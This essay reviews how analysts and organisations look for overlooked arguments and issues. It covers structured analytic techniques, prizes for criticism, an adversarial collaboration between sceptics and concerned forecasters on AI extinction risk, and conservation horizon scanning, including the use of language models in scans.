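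Artner and colleagues at the research organisation RAND reviewed 63 intelligence documents: 29 from the CIA, 14 from the National Intelligence Council, and 20 from a mixed sample. Eighteen showed signs of a structured technique. These generally covered a wider range of possible outcomes, while the others tended to rest on the assumption that current trends would continue.

A wider range may mean better coverage, but Artner and colleagues didn't check which documents proved accurate. The analysts also chose whether to use a technique, so those who did may already have been more open to alternatives, or may have had subjects that suited the technique better. One CIA paper presented the cases of two opposing teams without saying whether the analysts really disagreed. Nemeth's experiments suggest that readers might respond differently if they knew.

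Controlled tests avoid this problem by assigning the technique at random. Most have been tests of the *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer designed to stop analysts from settling on a favourite hypothesis. An analyst lists every hypothesis across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis. The analyst then chooses the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence in its favour.

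Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested the method on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. Half of them first had half a day of training in it, and the rest worked as they liked. The analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a man belonged to, using 12 clues and each tribe's share of the population. The correct answer was the Conda tribe, which had a probability of 46% under Bayes' rule if the clues were treated as independent.

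| | Used the method | Worked as they liked |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 pieces of evidence | 92% | 68% |
| Considered how informative the evidence was | 80% | 32% |
| Used the population shares | 12% | 52% |
| Chose the correct tribe | 36% | 33% |

The method made the analysts' lists more complete but did not clearly improve their answers. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time. With about 25 people in each group, the study could have missed a fairly large benefit or harm.

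The neglected population shares may help explain the result. The Conda made up 30% of the population and the Acanda only 5%. Dividing the correct probabilities by these shares shows that the 12 clues fitted the two tribes about equally well. An analyst who weighed the clues perfectly but ignored the shares would therefore have had almost no reason to favour either tribe. With the shares included, the Conda were nearly six times as likely as the Acanda. Heuer's method does not include instructions for using such background rates, so it can draw attention away from the most important item.

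The analysts also didn't follow the method closely. Only five of the 25 relied solely on evidence against each tribe, as Heuer recommends, and most also counted evidence in favour. This was arguably sensible, since supporting evidence is relevant too, but it means the experiment tested the training more than the method itself.

Other trials have been no more encouraging. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, asked 227 Canadian graduates whether gang members or street artists had painted graffiti in six invented cases. This time the evidence was uncertain, as it usually is in real investigations. People who used Heuer's method were no more consistent in their probabilities than people who used none. The experiment couldn't directly measure whether those probabilities were accurate. In an earlier experiment that Karvetski and Mandel describe,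 users of the method tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as independent, and pointing out the overlap made this worse. A table may encourage double counting because each row looks like a separate piece of evidence.

Older results are mixed. Artner and colleagues cite two military experiments from 2000. Structured hypothesis testing clearly improved accuracy in one and had little effect in the other. In a 2004 experiment, Heuer's method reduced bias only among people without a professional background in intelligence.

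Such methods may still be useful for finding gaps. These experiments couldn't test that, because the researchers supplied all the hypotheses and evidence. Dhami and colleagues mention a small study that came closer, comparing Heuer's method with a version that added standard critical questions about each argument. The 20 students searched more completely and stated their assumptions more clearly with the added questions, but it is unclear whether their conclusions improved.

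### Prizes for criticism

A prize can attract critics an organisation would not have thought to assign. Several such contests took place in 2022 and 2023 in and around effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible.

The largest by number of entries was the movement's own criticism and red teaming contest in 2022, which drew 341. A panel largely from within the movement awarded $120,000 to 31 of them. One top prize went to Alex Bates, who argued that the charity evaluator GiveWell should follow health economists in measuring uncertainty more formally when it estimates how much good a donation does. Another went to Jennifer Lin, who reviewed an influential forecast of when AI would transform the world. The forecast had compared the computing needs of AI with those of the human brain, and Lin thought it was much weaker evidence than people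 had taken it to be.

GiveWell held its own contest, Change Our Mind, later that year. It asked for criticism of its cost-effectiveness estimates that might alter its funding decisions, and judged the entries itself. Of the 49 entries, two were joint winners and received $20,000 each. In one, Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present checked the inputs to GiveWell's estimate for water treatment. In the other, Noah Haber argued more generally that GiveWell, which funds programmes whose estimated benefit is above a certain bar, should allow for the optimizer's curse when deciding which ones pass. GiveWell has since published ranges for the main inputs to its estimates for top charities, which makes the uncertainty easier to see but doesn't by itself remove the bias.

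Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk now called Coefficient Giving, ran its AI Worldviews Contest in 2023. It asked how likely AI that could match people in all areas was to arrive by 2043, and how likely such AI would be to cause an existential catastrophe if it arrived by 2070. Six entries shared $225,000. One of the two first prizes went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who argued that interest rates would be higher if financial markets expected such AI soon. The other went to Quintin Pope, who argued that human evolution is no evidence that an AI system's abilities would suddenly outpace its training in good behaviour.

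### When the sponsor chooses the winners

The sponsor of such a contest chooses the question, the judges and the winners, so it can pay for criticism it finds comfortable. Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have simply rewarded agreement in its AI Worldviews contest. It had spent heavily on AI risk, yet most of the winners argued that the danger was smaller or further away than many worried people thought. The judges also said that they didn't endorse everything in the winning entries, and that another panel could reasonably have chosen different ones.

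That is a better answer to the charge of flattery than to the charge of filtering, because a contest can still miss arguments that its judges find unconvincing or don't understand. Readers can partly correct for this if the losing entries are public, as most were in the effective altruism contest. The 31 winners were only 9% of the submissions, and a reader looking for gaps may learn more from the other 310.

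If a contest's question discourages people from writing some kinds of criticism, nobody can recover that criticism later. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in 2022 that the effective altruism contest took much of the movement's outlook for granted, so it would mostly attract criticism from people who shared that outlook. Scott Alexander, another blogger, replied that organisations often enjoy sweeping criticism because it doesn't oblige them to do anything, and that specific criticism is harder to accept. The top prizes went to specific criticism, which is easier to check and act on. But people who write specific criticism start from existing work, so they are less likely to notice a subject that nobody has worked on.

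A sponsor can make its promise more precise by offering to pay for a change in its own estimate. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by a cryptocurrency exchange, published its probabilities for several claims about AI and offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who persuaded it to change them by enough. The exchange collapsed two months later and the prize ended, so nobody found out how well the idea would have worked. The fund would also have had a conflict of interest, because it would have judged whether it had been persuaded and had to pay if it said yes. Outside judges could have removed that conflict, but they could only have said whether the fund *should* have changed its mind.

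## Adversarial collaboration

In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree run a study together under rules they agreed on beforehand, so neither side controls the question and the verdict the way a prize sponsor does.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman did much to promote the method. In 2001 he published a study with Ralph Hertwig on the *conjunction effect*, the tendency to judge two things together as more likely than one of them alone. For example, after reading about a woman who cares about social justice, many people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Hertwig thought the effect would disappear if experimenters asked about frequencies, such as how many of 100 such women are bank tellers. Kahneman disagreed, and the psychologist Barbara Mellers acted as arbiter.

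The method has roughly four parts:

1. *Agree on the question.* Both sides accept the wording, so neither can complain later that the study tested something else.
2. *Agree on the test.* Before seeing any results, they decide what to measure and which findings would change their minds.
3. *Appoint a neutral arbiter.* The arbiter settles disputes about the design and sometimes analyses the data.
4. *Report jointly.* The two sides publish together whatever the result, and state where they still disagree.

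Two opponents tend to find more arguments than two people who agree, even when they search separately. Adversarial collaboration also lets them check whether each has understood the other's list. If a resident who wants to close her street summarises the objections for an opponent, the opponent will notice if she has left out the objection about ambulances. Designing a test together can also reveal assumptions that neither side had written down. But adversarial collaboration can't be relied on to produce an argument that neither side has thought of.

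### The 2022 forecasting tournament

An adversarial collaboration about AI risk grew out of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to a post that Hadshar wrote with the institute, 89 experts and 80 *superforecasters* (people with an excellent record of predicting events in many fields) took part. Participants had incentives to forecast accurately and share persuasive arguments.

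The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

Some readers thought missing arguments could explain this. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had hardly encountered the case for AI risk before, and that a couple of months of discussion, which also covered a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb it. Others suspected the experts had spent too much time with people who shared their views. If either explanation was right, more time with well-informed opponents should have narrowed the gap.

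### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this in April and May 2023, with funding from Open Philanthropy. They describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), which they followed with a journal article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the study's researchers expected them to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. The question was whether, by 2100, AI would cause either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

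Over eight weeks, participants argued on an online forum and had a video call with an opponent every two weeks. On these calls, they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes that could change their estimates by 2030. The sceptics also read essays making the case for concern, and most of them attended sessions with outside experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

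| Estimated risk by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Little of this small convergence came from the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously after the release of the language model GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who had corrected a typing error.

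The strict definition of catastrophe explains only part of the gap. When the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 1% and 32%.

### Why the best crux would close so little of the gap

Two people who disagree strongly can still have an excellent crux. Suppose Alice puts the risk of catastrophe from AI at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both think catastrophe is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% likely if it doesn't. They disagree only about the chance of that growth, which Alice puts at 1% and Bob at 44%. By 2030 they will know whether it happened, and either way they will almost agree about the risk.

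To find such a question, the participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas, made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them, and spent about an hour on each of four questions. The best of these for reducing disagreement was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

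Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with two participants, whom they call Blake and Yael:

| | Blake, a sceptic | Yael, concerned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current estimate of the risk | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Finding the abilities would widen the gap between Blake and Yael, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly would. Not finding them, which both think is more likely, would narrow it. Blake gives the discovery a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, and a compromise between them is about 22%. Weighting the two possible gaps by that figure gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, only one point less than now. Rosenberg and colleagues put the reduction at 5.35%, using a logarithmic measure of disagreement.

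The sceptics' low estimates also limit how much they can expect to change their minds. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that she will later put it above 1%, because that chance alone would make her current estimate higher than 0.1%.

Some questions would probably widen the gap. For example, the researchers asked whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would say by 2030 that they had halved their estimates of the risk. If so, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, but the median sceptic's wouldn't change. The sceptics would learn most from whether superforecasters became more worried. Each group would therefore respond to changes of mind among people it already trusted. The answer to such a question might show that somebody has found a missing argument, but it wouldn't identify the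 argument.

The 5% figure applies to one question at a time, so it shouldn't be taken as a limit on what evidence could do. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask how people would react if several surprising things happened together. The forecasts were also unstable. One question was whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant put the risk of existential catastrophe at 37% if that happened, but after about an hour's work on essentially the same question, the median was 17%.

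### Closer agreement over a thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over a longer period. These included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average wellbeing to below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| When AI first causes one of these outcomes | Sceptics, median | Concerned participants, median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
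| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

Much of the disagreement between the sceptics and the concerned participants seems to be about timing. The sceptics put the total risk at 30% and the concerned participants put it at 40%. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, but the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

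This is weaker agreement than it looks. The wider set includes outcomes that humanity could recover from, so the two groups may still disagree about extinction over a thousand years. Nobody has a record of accurate forecasts over such a period, and people may give moderate probabilities to questions they have little idea how to answer.

### Whether either side was missing arguments

At the end of the project, participants listed the best three arguments on each side. Rosenberg and colleagues grouped the answers, which makes it possible to compare each side's own arguments with its opponents' summary of them:

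| Argument | Made by | In the other side's summary? |
|---|---|---|
| Survival would require many things to go right | Concerned | No |
| Past rates are a poor guide to something unprecedented | Concerned | Yes |
| AI is progressing fast | Concerned | Yes |
| AI systems with different goals would seek similar means, such as resources | Concerned | Yes |
| Making AI share human goals is a hard problem | Concerned | Yes |
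| Developers have incentives to be careless | Concerned | Yes |
| Extinction would require many things to go wrong | Sceptics | Yes |
| Killing everyone is hard | Sceptics | Yes |
| Theory without real examples deserves limited weight | Sceptics | Yes |
| There is little evidence that AI would want to harm people | Sceptics | No |
| People will probably learn to control AI | Sceptics | Yes |
| 2100 is too soon | Sceptics | No |

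By this count, the sceptics' summary had a recall of five out of six, and the concerned participants' summary had a recall of four out of six. The true figures are probably higher, because people could name only three arguments and may have known others. Two concerned participants mentioned elsewhere in the survey that companies might take a long time to put AI to use, which is part of the case that 2100 is too soon.

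Missing arguments therefore seem to explain little of the disagreement between these 22 people. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may still have misunderstood each other, or that really understanding a view may take more than being able to summarise it. A few participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics had left out the concerned group's first point, that survival would require many things to go right. Being listed first doesn't show that it was the most common answer, since Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a single participant's comment. But it may be unusually important, because it reverses the sceptics' first argument. Suppose five things each have an 80% chance of happening, so the chance that all five happen is 33%. If extinction requires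 all five, the risk is 33%, but if survival requires all five, the risk is 67%. Two people could know the same facts and still disagree because one started with what extinction requires and the other with what survival requires.

Rosenberg and colleagues also thought that the concerned group put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. Another reader replied that this is a general difference in outlook only if the group reasons the same way about other subjects. If it reasons this way only about AI, it might be making an exception for an idea it likes. A third suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, while a sceptic can point to history. That could explain why the concerned group argued as it did, but it doesn't make long theoretical arguments about the future more reliable.

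The choice of participants limits what the study can show about arguments that both sides missed. The concerned participants came largely through referrals from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and from the effective altruism community. This probably helped to find people who could explain the worried view well, but people from one network may share blind spots. The concerned group's median estimate of 20% also shouldn't be read as the view of AI experts in general. The sceptics were mostly generalists, so the study may have missed technical objections that a sceptical AI researcher would raise. They were paid for a median of 80 hours, while testing Sempere's complaint that the sceptical case is neglected would take years of work.

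### What has happened since

Short-term forecasts give early evidence of whose judgement to trust. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 2022 participants on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Overall, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate.

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress. Experts had predicted that an AI system would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters had predicted 2035, but AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, an entry in the online You On AI Field Guide, reports that superforecasters gave a probability of only 9.7% to the AI benchmark results that occurred. These errors are a reason to distrust sceptical arguments that depend on slow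 progress. They are weaker evidence against other sceptical arguments, such as the argument that killing everyone would be difficult.

Participants in the 2023 project also forecast whether AI would be responsible for solving an unsolved Hilbert problem, an unsolved Millennium Prize problem or the Collatz conjecture by 2030. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%, so the group less worried about catastrophe expected more of AI on this question.

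If they react as they predicted, such a solution would do little to settle their disagreement. The median sceptic's estimate of the risk was 0.12% if AI solved such a problem and 0.10% if it didn't. For the median concerned participant, the figures were 20% and about 24%, so a solution would, if anything, slightly reassure them. But people don't always react as they predict. Concerned participants mostly expected new AI policies to have little effect on their estimates, yet several lowered them during the project because policymakers were becoming more interested.

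Most of the project's questions can't have a negative answer before 2030. That includes the METR question, where a negative answer would do most to narrow the gap. A positive answer could come sooner, but the sides may not agree on what it means. One sceptic objected that an AI system might meet the criteria only barely. A reader of another copy of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought one of the criteria would be much harder than the rest for models that need specialised hardware. The institute also hopes to learn from the tournament's own 2030 questions whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about long-term risks, as it explains in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

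### Adversarial collaboration in other fields

Changing one's mind is uncommon in other adversarial collaborations too. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) contacted 87 scholars from 18 projects and heard from 29, who represented 13 projects. Of those who replied, about 34% reported that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave answers the researchers classed as complicated, such as having learned when their own theory holds and when their opponent's does.

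Nobody said the results had favoured the other side more, while five said their opponents should have changed their minds further. The results may have been mixed, as the arbiters who replied tended to think. But scholars whose theories did badly may have been less willing to answer, or may not have admitted defeat to themselves.

The survey gives some evidence that the method finds omissions. One team discovered that a choice in its analysis partly explained why its results contradicted an existing model. Another participant realised, too late for the study, that the two sides should have measured something they hadn't. Some participants said having to justify every decision to an opponent made them notice arbitrary choices. Most thought the work was better than their usual research, and nobody thought it was worse.

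Of the 29 people who replied to Isch and colleagues, 27 said they would do another adversarial collaboration, though nine of those only under particular circumstances. Most said it was harder than an ordinary project. These are people's opinions of their own work, and none of them had abandoned a collaboration, so the replies leave out people who quit because they found it unbearable or couldn't agree on a test.

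Even a large adversarial collaboration may end without a clear winner. *An Adversarial Collaboration on the Rigidity-of-the-Right, Rigidity-of-Extremes, or Symmetry* (Bowes et al., 2025) tested whether conservatives are slower than others to change their beliefs in response to evidence, whether people at both political extremes are, or whether left and right are equally rigid. Its two studies had 6,181 participants in total and found only very small effects. Such a result can still be useful, because a one-sided team might have presented a small effect as support for its own view.

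Language models may make the method easier to use. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used models to organise the competing claims in a dispute about how much members of minorities stand out to observers. The two sides then ran two preregistered experiments, and their levels of confidence became more similar. But the researchers didn't compare this with a collaboration without the models, so the experiments themselves may have brought the sides together.

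Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who promotes adversarial collaboration, co-wrote the AI risk study, the survey, the study of political rigidity and the one that used language models. He and his colleagues have been open about disappointing results, but a test of the method by people with no stake in it would be more convincing. For lists of arguments, independent researchers could give pairs of opponents and like-minded pairs the same amount of time, then have outside judges count the important considerations each pair missed.

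## Horizon scanning

A *horizon scan* is an organised search for emerging issues that few people have noticed. It may find serious problems that adversarial collaborators would miss, because they start from a claim they already disagree about. William Sutherland, a conservation scientist at the University of Cambridge, has led an annual horizon scan for wildlife conservation since 2009.

Sutherland started his horizon scanning because conservationists had missed the environmental costs of biofuels. In 2006 President George W. Bush announced a programme to introduce biofuels, and the European Union adopted similar policies. Sutherland and Ockendon recall in *Conservation issues on the horizon* that conservationists had not discussed these costs, which became apparent only much later. Sutherland thought conservationists could have foreseen them if they had been looking.

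### From 96 issues to 15

For the 2026 scan, the seventeenth, the panel had 26 scientists, practitioners and policymakers. Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, in *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, describe roughly five steps:

1. *Gather issues.* Each participant submitted two to five, drawing on their own research or asking other people. They consulted about 700 people and submitted 96 issues. Removing six as out of scope and merging duplicates left 88.
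2. *Score them privately.* Everyone gave each issue a single score from 1 to 1,000 for its novelty and its potential effect on global biodiversity in the next five to ten years. The organisers converted the scores to ranks.
3. *Shorten the list to 35.* The organisers flagged three high-ranking issues as too well known, because more than 55% of participants had heard of them. Participants could argue for keeping a well-known issue, or a low-ranked one that they considered important.
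4. *Investigate and discuss.* Each participant looked into four or five issues that they hadn't submitted, and the panel then debated all 35 at a workshop.
5. *Score again.* Participants scored each issue after discussing it, and the 15 with the best median ranks made the final list.

The final 15 issues include plastic cable that military drones leave behind, which can kill birds and livestock, and weight-loss drugs, which might reduce demand for farmland.

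Several of the rules are meant to limit bias. Participants scored the issues in one of three orders, so the same issues didn't always come last, when people were tired. Using ranks prevents someone who gives everything high scores from having extra influence. Using the median limits the effect of one strong opinion. If five people rank an issue 10th, 12th, 14th, 16th and 88th, its mean rank is 28 but its median is 14.

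*A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* (Seymour, Tolley and colleagues, 2026) describes some rules that South African researchers added. Their 14 participants reduced 51 issues to ten. Two anonymous "cynics" examined each shortlisted issue critically, and the person who had proposed it never spoke first. A countdown timer limited discussion of each issue to ten minutes, and nobody saw the first-round rankings beforehand.

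The median can also remove good issues. If nine of 26 people can see that an obscure issue is serious and the other 17 can't, its median rank will be poor. The nine can explain their view at the workshop, but the private scoring removes more than half of the issues before then, so they would have to use the exception for low-ranked issues.

The preference for novelty also leaves out important issues by design. The 2026 organisers ruled six issues out of scope, all about recent shifts in government funding, because, as Sutherland and colleagues explain, these are already happening and widely known. The final 15 are therefore not the 15 greatest threats to wildlife, and someone checking a general list of threats would also need the familiar ones.

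### What became of the first 15 issues

*Ten Years On* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019) reviewed what had happened to the 15 issues from the first scan. Five had become much more important, including microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile phones to collect environmental data. Six had developed moderately, one had had little effect, and three had not emerged.

The reviewers wrote a short account of each issue and counted how often scientific papers and news stories had mentioned it before and after the scan. They also scored how much each issue's importance had changed, using a procedure like the one for new issues. They surveyed 12 conservation organisations as well. The share of organisations working on an issue had risen for nine of the 15 issues and fallen for six.

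Eight of the nine reviewers had co-written the first scan, published as Sutherland, Clout and colleagues (2010), *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2010*, so they were largely judging their own work. Article counts are harder to slant than scores, but the number of papers on most subjects grows over time, and the scan itself may have drawn attention to its topics. Applying the same assessment to the issues that the panel rejected in 2009 would have helped. If a third of those had also become much more important, the panel would have done no better than picking at random from its own long list.

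A successful warning can also look like a false alarm. The 2016 scan included the danger of unregulated fishing in the central Arctic Ocean as the ice melts. An international agreement that took effect in 2021 bans such fishing for at least 16 years. If the ban holds, the problem may never develop, but the panel was still right to raise it.

The 2026 panel looked back on six entries from 2016, including the one on the Arctic, but didn't explain how it chose them, so they can't be used to work out a success rate. The evidence it cites can also be only loosely related to the original issue. For example, the panel says that artificial superintelligence, one of the 2016 issues, has developed rapidly, but its evidence is about conservationists using AI for tasks such as identifying species and analysing recordings.

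The 2019 reviewers found little evidence, across ten years of scans, that participants chose issues from their own specialities. This is reassuring about favouritism, but it doesn't show whether the scans missed subjects that nobody on the panel knew about. Sutherland and Ockendon say they have particularly struggled to find people with a good grasp of the wide range of new technologies. Asking outsiders helps to some extent, since people outside the panel suggested five of the final 15 issues for 2026.

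### Counting the issues a scan missed

The 2019 review measured the first scan's precision, the share of listed issues that turned out to be important. Precision was 33% if only the five biggest successes count and 73% if the six moderate ones count too. The review did not measure recall, the share of important new issues that the scan caught. Only a recall test would detect failures like the biofuels episode.

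To measure recall, researchers could ask people who haven't seen the 2009 list to name the conservation issues that became important over the following decade. They would then remove any that were already well known in 2009. To limit hindsight bias, they should also require a paper or news story from before the scan that mentioned the issue. Finally, they would look for the remaining issues in the panel's records. Suppose they end up with 40:

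| What happened to the issue in 2009 | Issues | Share of the 40 |
|---|---|---|
| The panel put it in the final 15 | 10 | 25% |
| Someone submitted it, but the panel cut it | 6 | 15% |
| Nobody submitted it | 24 | 60% |

In this example the scan's precision is 67% but its recall is only 25%. A list of 15 could include at most 38% of the 40 issues, so the long list is a fairer test of how well the participants searched. Better scoring might have kept the six issues the panel cut, but finding the other 24 would have required different people or sources. Because the scan is repeated every year, researchers should also check whether a later scan identified a missed issue soon enough to be useful.

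Nobody seems to have published such a test of the conservation scans. In *Ten‐year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation*, Jucker, Wintle and colleagues re-examined a list of research questions that conservation scientists had compiled in 2008. They rated each question for its relevance and for the effort researchers had put into it. These ratings can help identify neglected questions on the list, but not questions missing from it.

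A *national risk register* is a government's list of emergencies that could strike the country. Unlike Sutherland's scan, it keeps familiar dangers, but an entry can still leave out something important. The UK's 2017 register listed pandemic flu as a threat that could kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people. It had a separate entry for emerging infectious diseases, with a scenario of up to 100 deaths. COVID-19 was an emerging infectious disease, and by the end of 2022 more than 200,000 British death certificates had mentioned it. The register had included the right type of danger, but with a scenario that was far too small. In 2024 the public inquiry concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

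### Whether organisations respond

A scan is of little use if nobody acts on it. In *Enhancing the value of horizon scanning through collaborative review*, Sutherland, Allison and colleagues asked 12 conservation organisations to rate the 15 issues from the first scan by how much each could affect their work and how urgently they planned to respond. Each organisation then saw the others' ratings and could change its own.

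The organisations' expectations of action rose by 25% to 50% for eight of the issues and changed by less than 10% for the other seven. Seeing that others take an issue seriously may be a good reason to reconsider it, but some organisations may simply have followed the rest. There was no comparison group that reconsidered its ratings without seeing anyone else's. The ratings also weren't fully independent, because one came from the Cambridge Conservation Initiative and five from its members.

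Even after these changes, 59% of the ratings were for nothing more than tracking an issue. Comparing the organisations' plans with what happened later suggests that they were not good at picking the issues that would grow:

| Issue | Had heard of it | Planned to be involved | Later development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microplastic pollution | 23% | 25% | Grew greatly |
| Synthetic meat | 46% | 0% | Grew greatly |
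| Mobile phones as sensors | 69% | 75% | Grew greatly |
| Changes in bacteria that remove nitrogen from sediments | 15% | 33% | Did not grow |

"Planned to be involved" includes organisations that only saw a need for research or new policy. These are four of the 15 issues, and an organisation may reasonably ignore a growing issue outside its remit. A woodland charity, for example, has little reason to work on plastic in the sea.

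The organisations also named *triggers*, events that would make them take an issue more seriously. For synthetic meat, Butterfly Conservation named a large fall in production costs or in the income of livestock farmers. For stratospheric spraying, the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds named a government or company starting to spray particles. A trigger lets an organisation set an issue aside without forgetting it, although it may be too late to act once spraying has started.

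### Candidate issues from language models

Language models and related tools can read far more than 26 people can, and researchers have begun to use them to gather or sort material for scans. Schmidt, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval and artificial intelligence*, tested a tool on 12 sets of records from health scans and four outside datasets. A person marks a few records as relevant, and the tool moves the most similar ones to the top of the list. Reviewers could have found 95% of the relevant records while reading about 65% fewer records, provided they knew when they had reached 95%. With a rule for deciding when to stop, the reduction was only about 20%.

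That 95% is recall of records that people had already judged relevant, so it doesn't measure whether they had overlooked an issue. Sorting by similarity to known examples may also rank the most unusual items lower. A companion tool for news articles has a similar weakness, because it gives some priority to articles that several searches returned, and an early sign of something new might appear in only one search's results.

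Gathering more material also leaves more for people to discard. The Publications Office of the EU's *Research priorities for the long-term strategic research agenda for biodiversity* (2026) describes an AI-assisted analysis that found over 8,000 research gaps in 87 sources, which experts condensed into 127 questions. Many of the gaps presumably overlapped, but the experts still had great influence over what was kept. Like any review of documents, the analysis was also limited to what its sources mention. Seymour and colleagues point out that people can pick up information that isn't online yet and issues that have no established keyword.

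Models can also propose issues themselves. In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026), simulated participants used a Futures Wheel to trace the consequences of four AI products: a companion chatbot, a toy, a chatbot that imitates a dead person, and an imagined app for arranging one's own death. The models produced 103 systemic risks, meaning risks with wide effects on society. The researchers also ran the exercise with 42 experts and 42 laypeople, some of whom could ask an AI for suggestions. The human lists were narrower and much less systemic, but the experts' risks were judged more likely.

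The comparison partly favours the models, because the researchers had filtered the models' output for systemic risks. A review by seven senior specialists gives a better indication of gaps. They reviewed 85 of the models' risks, covering every product except the companion chatbot, and added 19 new ones. If all 19 are real and distinct, the models' list contained 82% of the combined 104 risks. As with any pooled list, the true recall is probably lower, especially since the specialists started from the models' list.

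*Artificial Intelligence-Related Risks in Interventional Pulmonology* is a 2026 study in which five models listed the risks of AI in a branch of lung medicine. Nobody yet knows which of those risks will materialise. The study treats such lists as hypotheses about what people are already saying about AI safety, and recommends them as a starting point for a panel of experts. Their reliance on existing discussion is a particular concern for horizon scanning, which aims to find issues that few people have written about.

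While preparing for the 2026 workshop of the main conservation scan, the organisers realised that someone had used generative AI to prepare two of the 35 issues. The panel examined both more strictly than the rest, and neither reached the final 15. This is very weak evidence against AI suggestions, since two issues picked at random from the 35 would both have missed the final list about 32% of the time. It is also unclear whether a model found the issues or only helped to write them up. O'Keefe's *Reporting the use of AI in horizon scanning* proposes a minimum set of details that scanners should report about their use of AI, which would help readers to tell the difference.
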